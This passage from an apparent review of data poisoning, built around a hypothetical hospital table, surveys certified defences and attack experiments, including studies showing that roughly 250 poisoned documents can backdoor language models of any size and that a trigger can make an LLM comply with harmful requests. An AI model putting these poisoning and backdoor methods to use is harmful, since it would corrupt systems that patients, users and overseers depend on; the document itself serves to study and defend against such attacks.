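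Finite Aggregation, introduced in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022), is a refinement that gives slightly stronger guarantees from the same records. It cuts the table into smaller pieces and gives each piece to several models. The hospital could make 125 pieces of four records and train 125 models on five pieces each, so that every model still sees 20 records. A false record now reaches five of 125 models, the same share as one in 25. But some of those five may already vote for the label the attacker wants, so he gains nothing by corrupting them.

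If the vote is 100 to 25 and the models that share each piece split four to one, each false record turns at most four votes and narrows the gap of 75 by at most eight, so the prediction survives nine changes instead of seven. This is a favourable case, since an attacker would look for pieces whose models all vote for the winning prediction. In experiments on three image collections, the method raised the share of certified predictions by at most 3.05, 3.87 and 4.77 percentage points. The method also requires five times as many models in this example, which adds little computation when each one trains on 20 rows.

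### Certificates against false labels

The damage is easier to bound when an attacker can only falsify outcomes. The method in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) in effect flips each training label with a fixed probability, trains a model on each of many such noisy copies and takes the majority prediction. Because labels are already flipped at random, a few falsified labels barely change which noisy copies are likely, so they don't overturn a clear majority. For linear models, the method can calculate the majority directly, without training on the copies.

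Random flips add many false records of the outcome when it is rare. At a flip probability of 10%, the hospital's noisy tables would still record about 45 of the 50 true deaths but would also record about 45 survivors as deaths, so half the recorded deaths would be false even without an attack. On CIFAR-10, smoothing certified half the test images against 175 flipped labels, while the label version of Deep Partition Aggregation certified half against 392.

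Both figures could understate what these models withstand, because the methods use only the models' outputs. Deep Partition Aggregation, for example, assumes that one false label in a part is enough to change the prediction of the model trained on it. That is plausible for a part of 20 records but pessimistic for a part of 100. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates how many flipped labels it takes to change each model's prediction, then finds the fewest flips that would overturn the vote.

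Suppose the hospital splits its records into five parts of 100, all five models predict survival, and changing any one model's prediction takes four flipped labels. An attacker has to change three of these predictions, which takes 12 flips, so the overall prediction survives 11. The ordinary count would certify only two. On CIFAR-10, Mohgaonkar and colleagues certified up to 26.5% more label flips (at the median) with ten parts than the ordinary count did with 1,000. This method is probably the most useful advance for small tables, which have too few records to split into many parts, although the evidence so far comes from images.

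Exact answers can sometimes be computed for small tables. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) considers a loan applicant who wants to know, or to exploit, the fewest label changes that would reverse the decision on his application. Finding that number is NP-complete for linear classifiers, so no known method does it in a manageable time for every large table, and the paper approximates it instead. But Mohgaonkar and colleagues describe LabelCert, an earlier exact method for very wide neural networks, as practical only for a few hundred training points, which is too few for most image collections but enough for the hospital's table.

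In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) write the attacker's choices, every step of training and the final test errors as one optimisation problem. Solving it finds the worst possible attack and proves that no attack is worse. They trained linear models on 80 records of iris flowers, 100 synthetic points and 320 diabetes patients, and allowed an hour for each problem. On the synthetic points, the solver proved the exact worst case for up to five flipped labels. For six or more, it ran out of time and gave a valid but looser bound. Each proof holds for one fixed starting point and one order of the training data, so retraining the model with a different random seed would require a new proof.

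Faster methods did much worse on the same data than this result of five labels in an hour. The approach in *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025), for instance, bounds the effect of poisoning without finding the exact worst case. Sosnin and colleagues report that existing methods of this kind gave a certified accuracy of 0% in every setting they tried, which they attribute to using smaller data sets than earlier work. With only 100 records, each one has more weight in a training step, so the bounds presumably widen until they exclude nothing. This is fairly direct evidence that a certificate developed on large data sets can become useless on small ones.

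### Nearest neighbours and decision trees

Some simple learners need no added voting scheme. A nearest-neighbour model finds the k training records most similar to the new patient and predicts their most common label. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, observe that this is already a vote, and that one added, removed or altered record changes at most one voter. If s₁ neighbours have the winning label and s₂ the runner-up, the prediction survives

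⌈(s₁ − s₂)/2⌉ − 1

poisoned records, where these brackets mean rounding up. With 15 neighbours, 12 of whom survived, the hospital's prediction withstands four. An altered record counts once here, whereas it counts twice in Deep Partition Aggregation.

This formula does not depend on the size of the table. Four false records are harmless in a table of 500 and in one of 50,000, if both use 15 neighbours and the vote is the same. A larger table helps because it can supply 150 neighbours who are still similar to the patient. In the small table, 150 neighbours would be nearly a third of all patients, and most would have little in common with the patient.

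Jia and colleagues also show that certifying each patient's prediction separately can overstate the danger to a group. For example, three false records might be enough to corrupt either of two predictions but not both at once. They prove joint guarantees for a variant that uses every record within a fixed distance. On handwritten digits, with 1,000 poisoned training images, joint certification raised certified accuracy by 15.1%.

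The nearest-neighbour certificate does not cover the choice of k, however. Modellers usually choose k by trying many values and keeping the one with the lowest error on held-out parts of the training data. Li and colleagues show that a false record far from the patient can change the chosen k, say from three to five, and so change the prediction without becoming one of the neighbours. Their method includes the choice of k and searches for counterexamples where it finds no proof. With up to 150 poisoned records in CIFAR-10, it settled every test case, while the method of Jia and colleagues settled 10%. In small clinical studies, too, a certificate for the final model alone would miss any poisoning that acts through the choice of settings or variables.

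A decision tree splits the records by a series of questions, such as whether lactate is above 4, and predicts the most common label in the patient's final group. Drews and colleagues follow the patient's path through every tree that the attacker's changes could produce, using ranges instead of single numbers. For example, if seven of the nine patients in a group survived and up to two of the nine records are false insertions, the true survival rate lies between 5/7 and 7/7. Both are above one half, so the prediction is safe, provided the questions that led to this group would have been the same without the false records. Where several questions might have been chosen, the method follows them all.

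They applied it to tables of ordinary clinical size, with 456 breast-tumour records and 664 mammography records. With about 0.5% of the records false and trees three questions deep, a proof attempt took 26 seconds on average for the tumour records and 0.2 seconds for the mammography records. The tool could prove almost nothing about the smallest set, 120 iris flowers, when the tree was allowed only one question. One of the two resulting groups was split evenly between two species, so a single record could decide the prediction for every flower in it. A second question separated the two species and made the predictions more stable.

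Meyer and colleagues extended the method to flipped labels and to deleted records. Their results for flipped labels on three datasets about people are below. The percentages are the shares of test predictions they could certify, with the approximate number of false labels in brackets.

| Data set | Training records | 0.1% false | 0.2% false | 0.4% false | 1% false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug Consumption | 1,262 | 94.5% (1) | 94.5% (2) | 92.1% (5) | 7.1% (12) |
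| COMPAS (reoffending) | 4,629 | 71.5% (4) | 47.8% (9) | 20.6% (18) | 3.0% (46) |
| Adult Income | 32,561 | 72.9% (32) | 70.2% (65) | 34.8% (130) | out of memory |

The smallest table did best at every rate shown, and it did better than COMPAS even with about the same number of false labels, so size cannot explain the differences. Meyer and colleagues attribute them to how cleanly the best first question separates the labels, and this separation is worst in COMPAS. The sudden fall for Drug Consumption between 0.4% and 1% is probably due to the model's simplicity. Its tree uses one question to split people into two groups, so a few more false labels can remove the certificate from everyone in a group at once.

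Deleted records did less damage than false labels. With 1% of the records missing from Drug Consumption, the tool still certified 85.1% of predictions.

An average over all test cases can also hide large differences between groups. With 0.4% of the COMPAS labels false, Meyer and colleagues certified the predictions for 50.4% of White women and for no Black people. Part of this gap could arise because the method fails to certify some predictions that would not change, but when the researchers altered the data at random, predictions for Black people also changed more often.

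### Possible worlds for missing entries

The certificates described so far concern whole records or their labels. In *Naive Bayes Classifiers over Missing Data*, Bian, Ouyang and colleagues (2024) consider missing feature values. They call each way of filling in all the missing values a possible world. A prediction is certain if the models trained on each of these worlds all agree on it. The number of worlds grows exponentially with the number of missing values, but for naive Bayes, a simple classifier based on counting, checking two extremes for each label is enough.

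Naive Bayes scores each label by its frequency times the frequency of each of the patient's feature values among records with that label. Of the n records in the table, let Nᵢ have label i. Among these, let Eᵢⱼ match the patient on feature j and let Mᵢⱼ have a gap there. The score, which Bian and colleagues call the support, is lowest when no gap hides a match and highest when every gap does:

lower support = (Nᵢ/n) × ∏ⱼ Eᵢⱼ/Nᵢ

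upper support = (Nᵢ/n) × ∏ⱼ (Eᵢⱼ + Mᵢⱼ)/Nᵢ

A label is certain if its lower support is greater than the upper support of every other label. The test is exact because each record has one known label, so the worst case for one label and the best case for another can occur in the same world.

In this example, two labels have ten records each, and each record has two features. Multiplying every support by n simplifies the arithmetic without affecting the comparison. Label A has eight matches on the first feature, six on the second and no gaps, so its support is 10 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 4.8. Label B has four matches on the first feature and five on the second, so its lower support is 10 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 2.0. If B has one gap, in the first feature, its upper support is 10 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5, which is below 4.8, so A is certain. If B instead has four gaps in the first feature and three in the second, its upper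 support is 10 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 6.4, and A is no longer certain.

The certificate holds regardless of why the values are missing. The possible worlds are the same whether technicians forgot the values, doctors saw no need for a test or an attacker blanked the entries. The certificate also holds however the modeller fills the gaps, provided each filled value occurs in the data. The method could even cover false entries if the hospital knew which ones might be false. For example, the hospital could blank every lactate value that a suspect clerk had entered and check which predictions remained certain.

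However, the extremes may be highly implausible, and they become more so with each incomplete feature. If a label has as many gaps as matches on each of d features, its upper support is 2ᵈ times its lower support. This ratio is 2 if only lactate is incomplete and more than 1,000 if ten features are. The method also requires complete labels and features sorted into categories, so the hospital would have to replace exact lactate values with bands.

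Bian and colleagues then study the reverse problem of how few entries an attacker must blank in a complete table to make a prediction uncertain. For a single patient, a fast method finds the minimum. The attacker blanks either only entries that match the patient in records with the predicted label, or only entries that don't match the patient in records with a rival label. Under both plans the attacker always works on the feature with the fewest matches, then chooses the plan that needs fewer blanks.

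In the example without gaps, A's weaker feature has six matches. Blanking four of them lowers A's lower support to 10 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 1.6, below B's 2.0. Raising B's upper support above A's 4.8 would take five blanks. At least four of the table's 40 feature entries must therefore be blanked to make the prediction uncertain.

The problem is NP-complete for several patients at once with three or more features, because one blank affects every patient who shares the erased value. This gives the hospital little protection, since an attacker can still find a workable set of blanks by solving the problem for each patient separately and combining the results, though he may erase more entries than necessary.

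Bian and colleagues ran their experiments on ten public tables, including data on heart disease, fetal health and company bankruptcy. The tables were complete, so for the certification tests they removed between 20% and 80% of the entries at random. Checking 16 test cases with their fastest version took far less time than training on 100 randomly chosen ways of filling in the missing entries, and agreement among those 100 would not have proved that a prediction holds for every possible way. In the attack tests, the attacker often had to blank only a small share of the entries, though the share was much lower for a fitness-club table than for one on wine quality.

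Bian and colleagues leave random forests and boosted trees, both common choices for tabular data, to future work. Also, a prediction can become uncertain without changing. With the four blanks in the example, the model may still predict A, depending on how the modeller fills them.

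## Experiments on training-set size: the number of poisoned records against their share

An experiment measures how often attacks succeed, but unlike a certificate, it covers only the attacks that researchers try. By also varying the amount of clean data, researchers can test whether an attacker who succeeds with five false records among 500 would need five or 500 among 50,000.

If only the share of poisoned records matters, an attack's success rate should stay the same when the training set and the number of poisoned records grow in proportion. If only the number matters, the success rate should rise in that case, and it should stay the same when clean records are added and the number of poisoned ones is fixed. The number needed for an attack to succeed may also grow, but more slowly than the training set. Wang and colleagues cite a provable attack in which it grows roughly with the square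 root of the training set's size, as it did for patients with nearly even odds, provided the attacker had some chance of succeeding without poisoning any records.

### One per cent of 500 images and of 50,000

In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) tested four attacks that alter images slightly without changing their labels. They kept the poisoning rate at 1% and enlarged the training set from 500 CIFAR-10 images to 50,000, so the number of poisoned images rose from five to 500.

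Two of the attacks aim at a single target image. Feature collision changes each poisoned image until the network's internal description of it nearly matches its description of the target. Convex polytope changes several images so that the target's internal description is a weighted average of theirs. The other two are backdoors triggered by a small patch. The clean-label backdoor makes the object in the image harder to recognise and adds the patch, so the network learns to rely on the patch. In the hidden-trigger backdoor, no training image shows the patch, but the network's internal descriptions of the poisoned images resemble those of patched ones.

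These were the success rates with 1% of the images poisoned:

| Training images | Poisoned images | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 46% | 100% | 6% | 26% |
| 2,500 | 25 | 67% | 98% | 2% | 43% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 72% | 82% | 4% | 55% |
| 30,000 | 300 | 72% | 55% | 30% | 59% |
| 50,000 | 500 | 78% | 26% | 92% | 53% |

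If only the share of poisoned images mattered, the results in each column would be about the same at every training-set size. Three of the attacks did better on the largest set than on the smallest, as expected if the number of poisoned images mattered. Convex polytope did far worse on the largest set, even with a hundred times as many poisoned images.

The columns are not comparable with one another because each attack was tested on the network and training method of its original test. Schwarzschild and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with the same setup for every attack, retraining only the last layer of a network trained on other images. The attacks succeeded much less often. Convex polytope worked in 19% of trials with five poisoned images in 500, in 33% with 25 in 2,500 and in 4% with 500 in 50,000. Neither backdoor attack ever succeeded in more than 10% of trials.

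They also varied the poison count while keeping the training set at 2,500 images. With 250 poisoned images, feature collision succeeded in 93% of trials in this set, compared with 14% in a set of 25,000. For convex polytope, the figures were 49% and 2%. The same number of poisoned images was much less effective in the larger set, so the count alone does not determine success either. The share within a class may explain part of the difference. All the poisoned images come from one class, and 250 images make up that entire class in the smaller set but only about a tenth of it in the larger one.

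The number of poisoned records needed also varies by target. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, ran a stronger attack from the same benchmark on 50,000 images and reduced the number of poisoned images from 500 to 50. The success rate fell from 99% to 66% when the targets were pictures of dogs that clean models had often misclassified during training, and from 96% to 26% when they were pictures of dogs that clean models had almost always classified correctly.

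This measure did not predict vulnerability consistently on another collection with only 500 images per class, which Xu and colleagues attribute to noisy training on so few examples. It may therefore be unreliable for finding the most exposed patients in the hospital's table, which has only 50 deaths.

### The same 250 documents in 20 times as much text

The best evidence that the number of poisoned records matters comes from language models. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mostly used about 20 tokens (word fragments) of training text per parameter, so the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text, each of which began normally and then continued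 with a trigger phrase and random gibberish.

With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without it. With 100, none did so reliably. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

Larger models also learn from fewer examples, which could have cancelled out the dilution. To test this, Souly and colleagues trained the models with 600 million and 2 billion parameters on half and on double the usual amount of text. The backdoor again appeared after a similar number of poisoned documents. The experiment covers only a fourfold range of data, but it separates the effect of the amount of data from that of model size.

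Their fine-tuning experiments are closer in size to an ordinary table. They gave GPT-3.5-turbo, an already trained model, further training on sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 questions and answers. In the poisoned examples, the question ended with a trigger and the answer was in German. For all three sizes, the attack success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples:

| Fine-tuning examples | Poisoned examples for 80% success | Poisoning rate |
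|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50–90 | 5–9% |
| 10,000 | 50–90 | 0.5–0.9% |
| 100,000 | 50–90 | 0.05–0.09% |

Most of these settings had only two or three runs, and many on the largest training set had one. A second experiment, in which the trigger made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests, showed the same pattern with five runs per setting. The backdoor was hard to notice even at a high poisoning rate. One model trained with 100 poisoned examples out of 1,000 complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and refused all those without it.

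Souly and colleagues summarise the GPT-3.5-turbo results with a fitted formula,

success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^k),

where n is the size of the set and k the number of poisoned examples. The rounded constants are too coarse to give k itself, but the formula shows how slowly k changes with n. Going from 1,000 examples to 100,000 raises the k needed for 80% success by about 17%, and going from 1,000 down to 500 lowers it by about 4%. A set of 500 would then need some 48 to 87 poisoned examples, or 10% to 17% of the total. This is an extrapolation to a size they did not test, and they warn that many other formulas would fit their data.

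The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model, mattered much more than the amount of data. In sets of 1,000, lowering the learning rate to a sixteenth raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. In another experiment, the model needed more poisoned examples when they were packed densely into each training step. The researchers suspect that a backdoor requires a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data. A fixed number of false records is denser in a small table, so the number needed could be somewhat higher than the formula gives.

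Anthropic, which took part in the research, says the result concerns simple backdoors with low-stakes effects, and that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviour.

### Why clean data may fail to dilute a backdoor

Logistic regression makes it easier to see why the amount of clean data can matter so little. Suppose the hospital's model has a weight w for the trigger, and training includes the usual penalty λw²/2, which keeps weights small. The attacker adds k high-risk patients who carry the trigger and records them as survivors. If no genuine patient has the trigger, the genuine records drop out of the equation for w, which is

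k(1 − p) = λw,

where p is the probability of survival that the model gives the poisoned records. To raise a patient's predicted chance of survival from 10% to 50%, w has to be ln 9, or about 2.2. With λ = 1 and the other weights held fixed, k is 2.2/0.5 = 4.4. Five poisoned records are enough, whether the table has 500 rows or 50,000.

However, some software averages the prediction error over all records before adding the penalty, which in effect makes λ grow with the table. If five poisoned records are enough in a table of 500 under this convention, a table of 50,000 needs 440. This setting can therefore determine whether the same attack on the same kind of model depends on the number of poisoned records or on their share, and few clinical papers are likely to report it.

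The choice of trigger also matters because a rare ward code appears in genuine records, unlike a nonsense phrase, which never appears in ordinary text. If 1% of patients have the code, a table of 500 records contains five genuine ones that contradict the poisoned ones, and a table of 50,000 contains 500. The earlier combination of a ward code and an oddly precise body weight avoids this problem because no genuine patient has both.

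Adding clean data can strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on handwritten digits. The training set included 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, all with a white patch and labelled as 7, and correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The network classified 9.8% of new images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 as 7 when they carried the patch. This figure rose to 60.5% after the researchers added 9,000 unpatched, correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 to the training set.

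Before the addition, every image of a digit from 0 to 4 in the training set had the label 7, so the network could learn to associate the label with the digits' shapes. Afterwards, only the patch distinguished the images labelled 7 from the rest. The effect also appeared in language models fine-tuned on only 970 examples. With the trigger present, 6.7% of their answers were misaligned (harmful or hostile, for instance) when all the examples were poisoned, compared with 15.7% when a fifth were.

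The attacker still needs a minimum number of poisoned examples. In one experiment, Clarke and colleagues paired obsolete bird names with the user name Michael, and the model began to answer Michael in a 19th-century manner. It did so in 77.3% of answers with 600 poisoned examples and 20,000 clean ones, and in 7.7% with 100 poisoned examples in a set of the same total size.

This probably changes little for the hospital, because nearly all its genuine patients lack the trigger and so already supply the contrast. But it means an auditor who trains a model only on a suspicious batch of records could find nothing wrong with them.

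### Attacks on overall accuracy

Clean data has a better chance of diluting an indiscriminate attack, because many genuine records contradict the false ones. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted different shares of the training text of language models and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The damage Δ approximately followed a power law,

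Δ ≈ Cεᵃ,

where ε is the poisoning rate. The share is therefore the natural measure here, although C and a changed with the size of the model and the length of training.

They also analyse a simplified linear regression in which extreme values are fairly common. Here the exponent a depends on the number of records per feature. It is q/(q + 2) when the number of features grows in proportion to the number of records, and 2 − 2/q when records are far more plentiful, where q describes how quickly extreme values become rarer. For q = 4, these are 0.67 and 1.5, so reducing the poisoning rate to a tenth divides the damage by about 5 in the first case and by about 32 in the second. A low poisoning rate is thus less reassuring in a table with few records per feature, at least in this idealised model.

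*Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) similarly reports that, at a fixed share of poisoned records, larger training sets appeared harder to poison. Some earlier studies had used only part of a data set, which could have made their attacks look stronger than they would be on the full set. It also made the attacks seem to need less computation, since some methods construct the poisoned points one at a time.

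### What 100 to 500 samples would mean for 500 patients

Abtahi and colleagues apply to health care the finding that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned samples rather than their share. Drawing on a synthesis of 41 security studies, they report that attacks using 100 to 500 poisoned samples typically succeed at least 60% of the time, whatever the size of the data set. According to their summary, poisoning an image network takes roughly 200 to 400 samples whether it is trained on 10,000 images or a million. They attribute this to repeated exposure during training, which usually passes over the data three to five times, so 250 poisoned samples give the model 750 to 1,250 exposures to the false pattern, however much clean data there is.

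If the figure holds, an insider who contributed 250 false images to a collection of a million pooled by hospitals could plant a backdoor while controlling only 0.025% of the data. A rule that tolerated up to 0.1% of suspect records, for example, would miss the attack.

The inference to small tables is much weaker. The summary includes no simple models of patient records, and its smallest training set has 1,000 examples. Abtahi and colleagues ran no attacks themselves. The top of their range equals the number of records in the hospital's whole table, and an attacker could not relabel even 100 deaths as survivals because the table contains only 50. Even the bottom of the range, as a share of the table, is more than twice the 9.1% at which, by Kearns and Li's theorem, no learner can guarantee an error below 10%.

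Attacks can succeed with fewer poisoned records than this figure, so it does not show that small tables are safe, even though few insiders could falsify 100 of 500 records without anyone noticing. In the original setting of the convex polytope attack, Schwarzschild and colleagues recorded success in every trial with five poisoned images among 500, although that attacker knew the network and had only one target. The logistic regression above also needed only five.

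The argument from exposures leads to a similar conclusion. A modeller can easily train on 500 rows for 200 passes, which would give five false records 1,000 exposures in total. Nothing in the argument distinguishes repeating five records from showing 250 different ones, although the two are not the same. The argument also leaves out the clean records, each of which is repeated just as often. Clean records can be ignored if they lack the trigger, but they matter a great deal if the attacker has relabelled ordinary patients who resemble many others.

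Abtahi and colleagues cite Schwarzschild's study to show that percentages are a poor measure of an attacker's strength. The study supports that, but its results for 250 poisoned images in sets of 2,500 and 25,000 are equally evidence against using a fixed number of poisoned records. Abtahi and colleagues also state that small, specialised collections of 10,000 to 50,000 medical images are more vulnerable, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that dataset size makes no difference.

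### Experiments with about a thousand examples or fewer

Few experiments compare small training sets of different sizes. *Towards Class-Oriented Poisoning Attacks Against Neural Networks* (2020) used sets of 100, 500 and 1,000 examples to retrain a network that had already learned from other data, and tested the same percentages of poisoned examples at each size. A simple label-flipping attack had almost no effect on the set of 100 at any percentage, and at every percentage it was stronger on larger sets. The paper's own attack, which steers errors towards or away from a chosen class, worked better than label flipping on the set of 100. It was also stronger on larger sets when the percentage was low, but at higher percentages it worked best on the set of 500.

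The small training set seems to have protected the network against the crude attack, perhaps because 100 examples barely change a network already trained on many others. The hospital's logistic regression has no earlier training.

*Property Inference From Poisoning* (2021) used census records, which are more like a clinical table, in training sets of 100 to 1,500, and the attack became more successful as the sets grew. However, the attacker in this study poisons the model so that its answers reveal something about the other people in the data, such as how common a characteristic is among them. The attack relies on the model having learned the general pattern well, which takes more records. An attacker who only wants a wrong prediction may benefit from a badly fitted model, so his attack could become less successful as the training set grows.

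*Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data* (2023) tested how many poisoned rows a backdoor needs when the trigger covers more or fewer features. Larger triggers needed fewer poisoned rows, but this advantage mostly disappeared once the poisoning rate passed about 0.5%. One model did not fit this pattern on the SDSS table, which the paper attributes to the model's high capacity and the table's small size. That may be right, but tables differ in much more than size, so confirming it would require an experiment on larger and smaller samples of the same table.

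No published experiment seems to keep the number of poisoned patient or loan records fixed while varying the number of genuine ones below 1,000. A researcher could run one by drawing tables of 250, 500 and 1,000 patients from one large hospital database, putting 5, 10, 25 or 50 poisoned records into each, and repeating every combination with new draws. About 100 repetitions would give a standard error of at most five percentage points. Fitting a logistic regression to 500 rows takes well under a second, so fitting all 1,200 models would take less than an hour.

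## Experiments on tables of records: which models and data sets are easiest to poison

Researchers have poisoned many tables of a few hundred or a few thousand records, usually without varying the size of the table. It is therefore hard to tell from these experiments whether the number or the share of false records matters, but the effect of poisoning clearly depends on the model and the table. For example, the same false record can determine nearly all of one model's predictions and almost none of another's.

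### False patients in a drug-dosing model

In 2018, Jagielski and colleagues made the first systematic study of poisoning linear regression, which predicts a number instead of a class. One of their tables described patients who took warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting. The model predicted each patient's dose from demographic details, two genes and other medicines. The other two tables recorded the interest rates of loans and the sale prices of houses. The researchers cut each table to 1,400 records to make them the same size, and trained on a third of these, about 467.

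Their attack is one optimisation problem inside another. The inner problem is ordinary training: given the genuine records D and the false records P, find the parameters θ*(P) that minimise the training loss on D and P together. In the outer problem, the attacker chooses the P that maximises

W(D′, θ*(P)),

where W is the model's mean squared error on a set of untouched records D′.

The attacker starts with copies of randomly chosen genuine records and gives them opposite outcomes. All values run from 0 to 1, so an outcome of 0.2 becomes 0.8 or is set to 1. He then adjusts one false record at a time in the direction that raises W, retrains the model and continues until the error stops growing. To find that direction, he must know how the trained parameters would shift if the false record changed slightly. For linear regression, a formula gives this shift, much as influence scores do for deleted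 records.

Earlier attacks of this type were designed for classification and changed only the features. In regression, the attacker can also change the outcome. On the house price data, an attack that changed both and measured its success on separate validation records caused 6.8 times as much error as a classification attack adapted to regression.

Jagielski and colleagues added about 117 false patients to the 467 genuine ones in the warfarin training set, so that 20% of the records were false. With LASSO, a form of linear regression that sets weak weights to zero, the predicted dose changed by at least 139% for half the patients and by at least 359% for a tenth. An increase of 139% would raise the original median dose of 30 milligrams a week to about 72. With about 41 false patients, or 8% of the training set, half the doses still changed by at least 75%. These models had no defence, but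 a filter proposed in the same paper undid most of the damage.

This attacker knew the whole training set but did not need all of it. False records prepared on a substitute sample of warfarin patients did slightly more damage than those prepared on the real training set. A cruder attack needs only the averages and correlations of the features and a way to query the model. It draws random records that match these statistics, then pushes every value to one end of its range. It usually did less damage than the full optimisation but took a fraction of a second instead of several minutes. The main protection for a small table here is the number of false records required. One insider could hardly add 41 patients to a table of about 500 without someone noticing.

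The house-price table was much easier to poison than the loan table. At a poisoning rate of 20%, the best optimisation attack on LASSO raised the mean squared error to 0.369 for house prices and 0.038 for loans, which correspond to typical errors of 61% and 19% of the full range. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that the attacks had less effect on the loan model because a straight line fitted the loans poorly from the start. When genuine records lie close to the line, false records can be placed further from them and shift the line more. The number of features may also have contributed. After coding, the house table had 275 features and the loan table 89, so with about 467 records each, the average leverage of a house was three times that of a loan.

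### One false copy of the target

An attacker who wants to change a single prediction needs far fewer false records. Alparslan tested the simplest such attack on 30 tables with numerical features and two classes. The attacker copies the row whose prediction he wants to change, gives the copy the wrong label and overwrites a randomly chosen row with it. The model had between 432 and 2,400 rows to use from each table, so five copies made up at most 1.2% of those rows.

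Alparslan attacked two tabular foundation models, TabICL and TabPFN, and three ordinary models trained on the same poisoned rows. One was logistic regression, and the other two combine many decision trees. A random forest averages trees grown independently on random samples of the records, while CatBoost builds its trees in sequence so that each corrects the errors of those before it. On most tables there were 50 target rows, and an attack counted only if the model had predicted the target correctly beforehand. These are the shares of correct predictions that the copies reversed, averaged over the 30 tables:

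| Model | 1 copy | 2 copies | 3 copies | 5 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 98.7% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| TabPFN | 65% | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| TabICL | 53% | 79% | 94% | 99% |
| CatBoost | 52% | 80% | 93% | 99% |
| Logistic regression | 1.8% | 3% | 5% | 9% |

To check that the false label caused these reversals, Alparslan repeated every attack with copies that carried the true label. These copies reversed only one correct prediction across all tables, models and numbers of copies. They also tended to correct wrong predictions, with a single copy correcting 79% of TabICL's and 84% of TabPFN's.

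The attack barely changed performance on the other test rows. Alparslan measured this performance by the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. For the foundation models, the AUC changed by at most 0.001 on average and by about 0.01 on the most affected table. A hospital that monitored only its model's overall accuracy would miss such an attack.

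### Why the forest gives way and logistic regression does not

The random forest's result follows from its default settings. Each tree trains on a random sample of the rows, drawn with replacement, so any given row has about a 63% chance of being included. The tree keeps splitting until every final group holds only one label. No split can separate two identical rows, so if the sample includes the false copy, the target ends up in the same group as the copy and the tree predicts the wrong label. A majority of the trees, about 63 of the 100, therefore vote for the wrong label. The argument does not depend on the number of rows, so one copy should work as well among 50,000 records as among 500. Requiring at least ten records in each final group would probably weaken the attack a good deal, and Alparslan notes that more strongly regularised models might resist better.

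Logistic regression pools information from the whole table. With 20 parameters and 500 records, the average leverage is 0.04, so a prediction rests on the equivalent of roughly 25 records. Suppose the hospital's model gives a patient a 10% risk of death, equivalent to 2.5 deaths among those 25. Adding one false copy of the patient's record, marked as a death, raises the risk to 3.5/26, or 13%. Raising it to 50% would take about 20 copies. In a table of 50,000 records, the same calculation gives 2,000 copies, so a larger table protects logistic regression, unlike the forest.

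Alparslan counted an attack as a success only if the predicted probability crossed 50%, but hospitals often act at lower risks. If this hospital reviewed every patient with a predicted risk above 20%, four copies would be enough to trigger a review. Logistic regression was also the least accurate of the five models on these tables. Its mean AUC was 0.885, compared with 0.958 for TabICL and 0.962 for TabPFN, although Alparslan had chosen the tables on which the foundation models did well.

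The exceptions fit this explanation. Five copies reversed more than a fifth of logistic regression's predictions on only six of the 30 tables. Five of those six had fewer than 45 rows per feature, compared with two of the other 24. The sixth was the credit-card table, which had four genuine rows of the minority class.

### What the individual tables suggest about size

Alparslan did not vary the size of any table, but the tables themselves differed in size. Five supplied fewer than 1,100 rows to the model, and the other 25 supplied at least 1,920. The published results for individual tables give these averages:

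| Model and number of copies | Five smaller tables | 25 larger tables |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest, 1 copy | 99% | 99% |
| CatBoost, 1 copy | 85% | 46% |
| TabPFN, 1 copy | 81% | 62% |
| TabICL, 1 copy | 53% | 53% |
| Logistic regression, 5 copies | 18% | 7% |

Logistic regression and CatBoost were easier to attack on the smaller tables, while table size made no difference for the random forest, as expected. CatBoost may be easier to attack on small tables because each of its trees makes at most six successive splits, which divide the rows into at most 64 groups. With 2,400 rows, the average group has at least 37 rows to outweigh a false copy, but with 432 rows it may have only seven.

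This is weak evidence, because there are only five tables and they differ from the others in many ways besides size. Results varied widely even among tables of the same size. One copy reversed every TabICL prediction on a table of brain-wave measurements, labelled by whether the person's eyes were open or closed, but none on a table of pulsar signals, though both had 2,400 rows. The tables that were easy to poison were largely the same for the two foundation models (a rank correlation of 0.80), but CatBoost's order was almost unrelated to theirs (0.10 and 0.21). On the pulsar table, for example, one copy reversed 59% of CatBoost's predictions. Vulnerability therefore depends on both the model and the table, so a hospital cannot infer it from a test on a different model.

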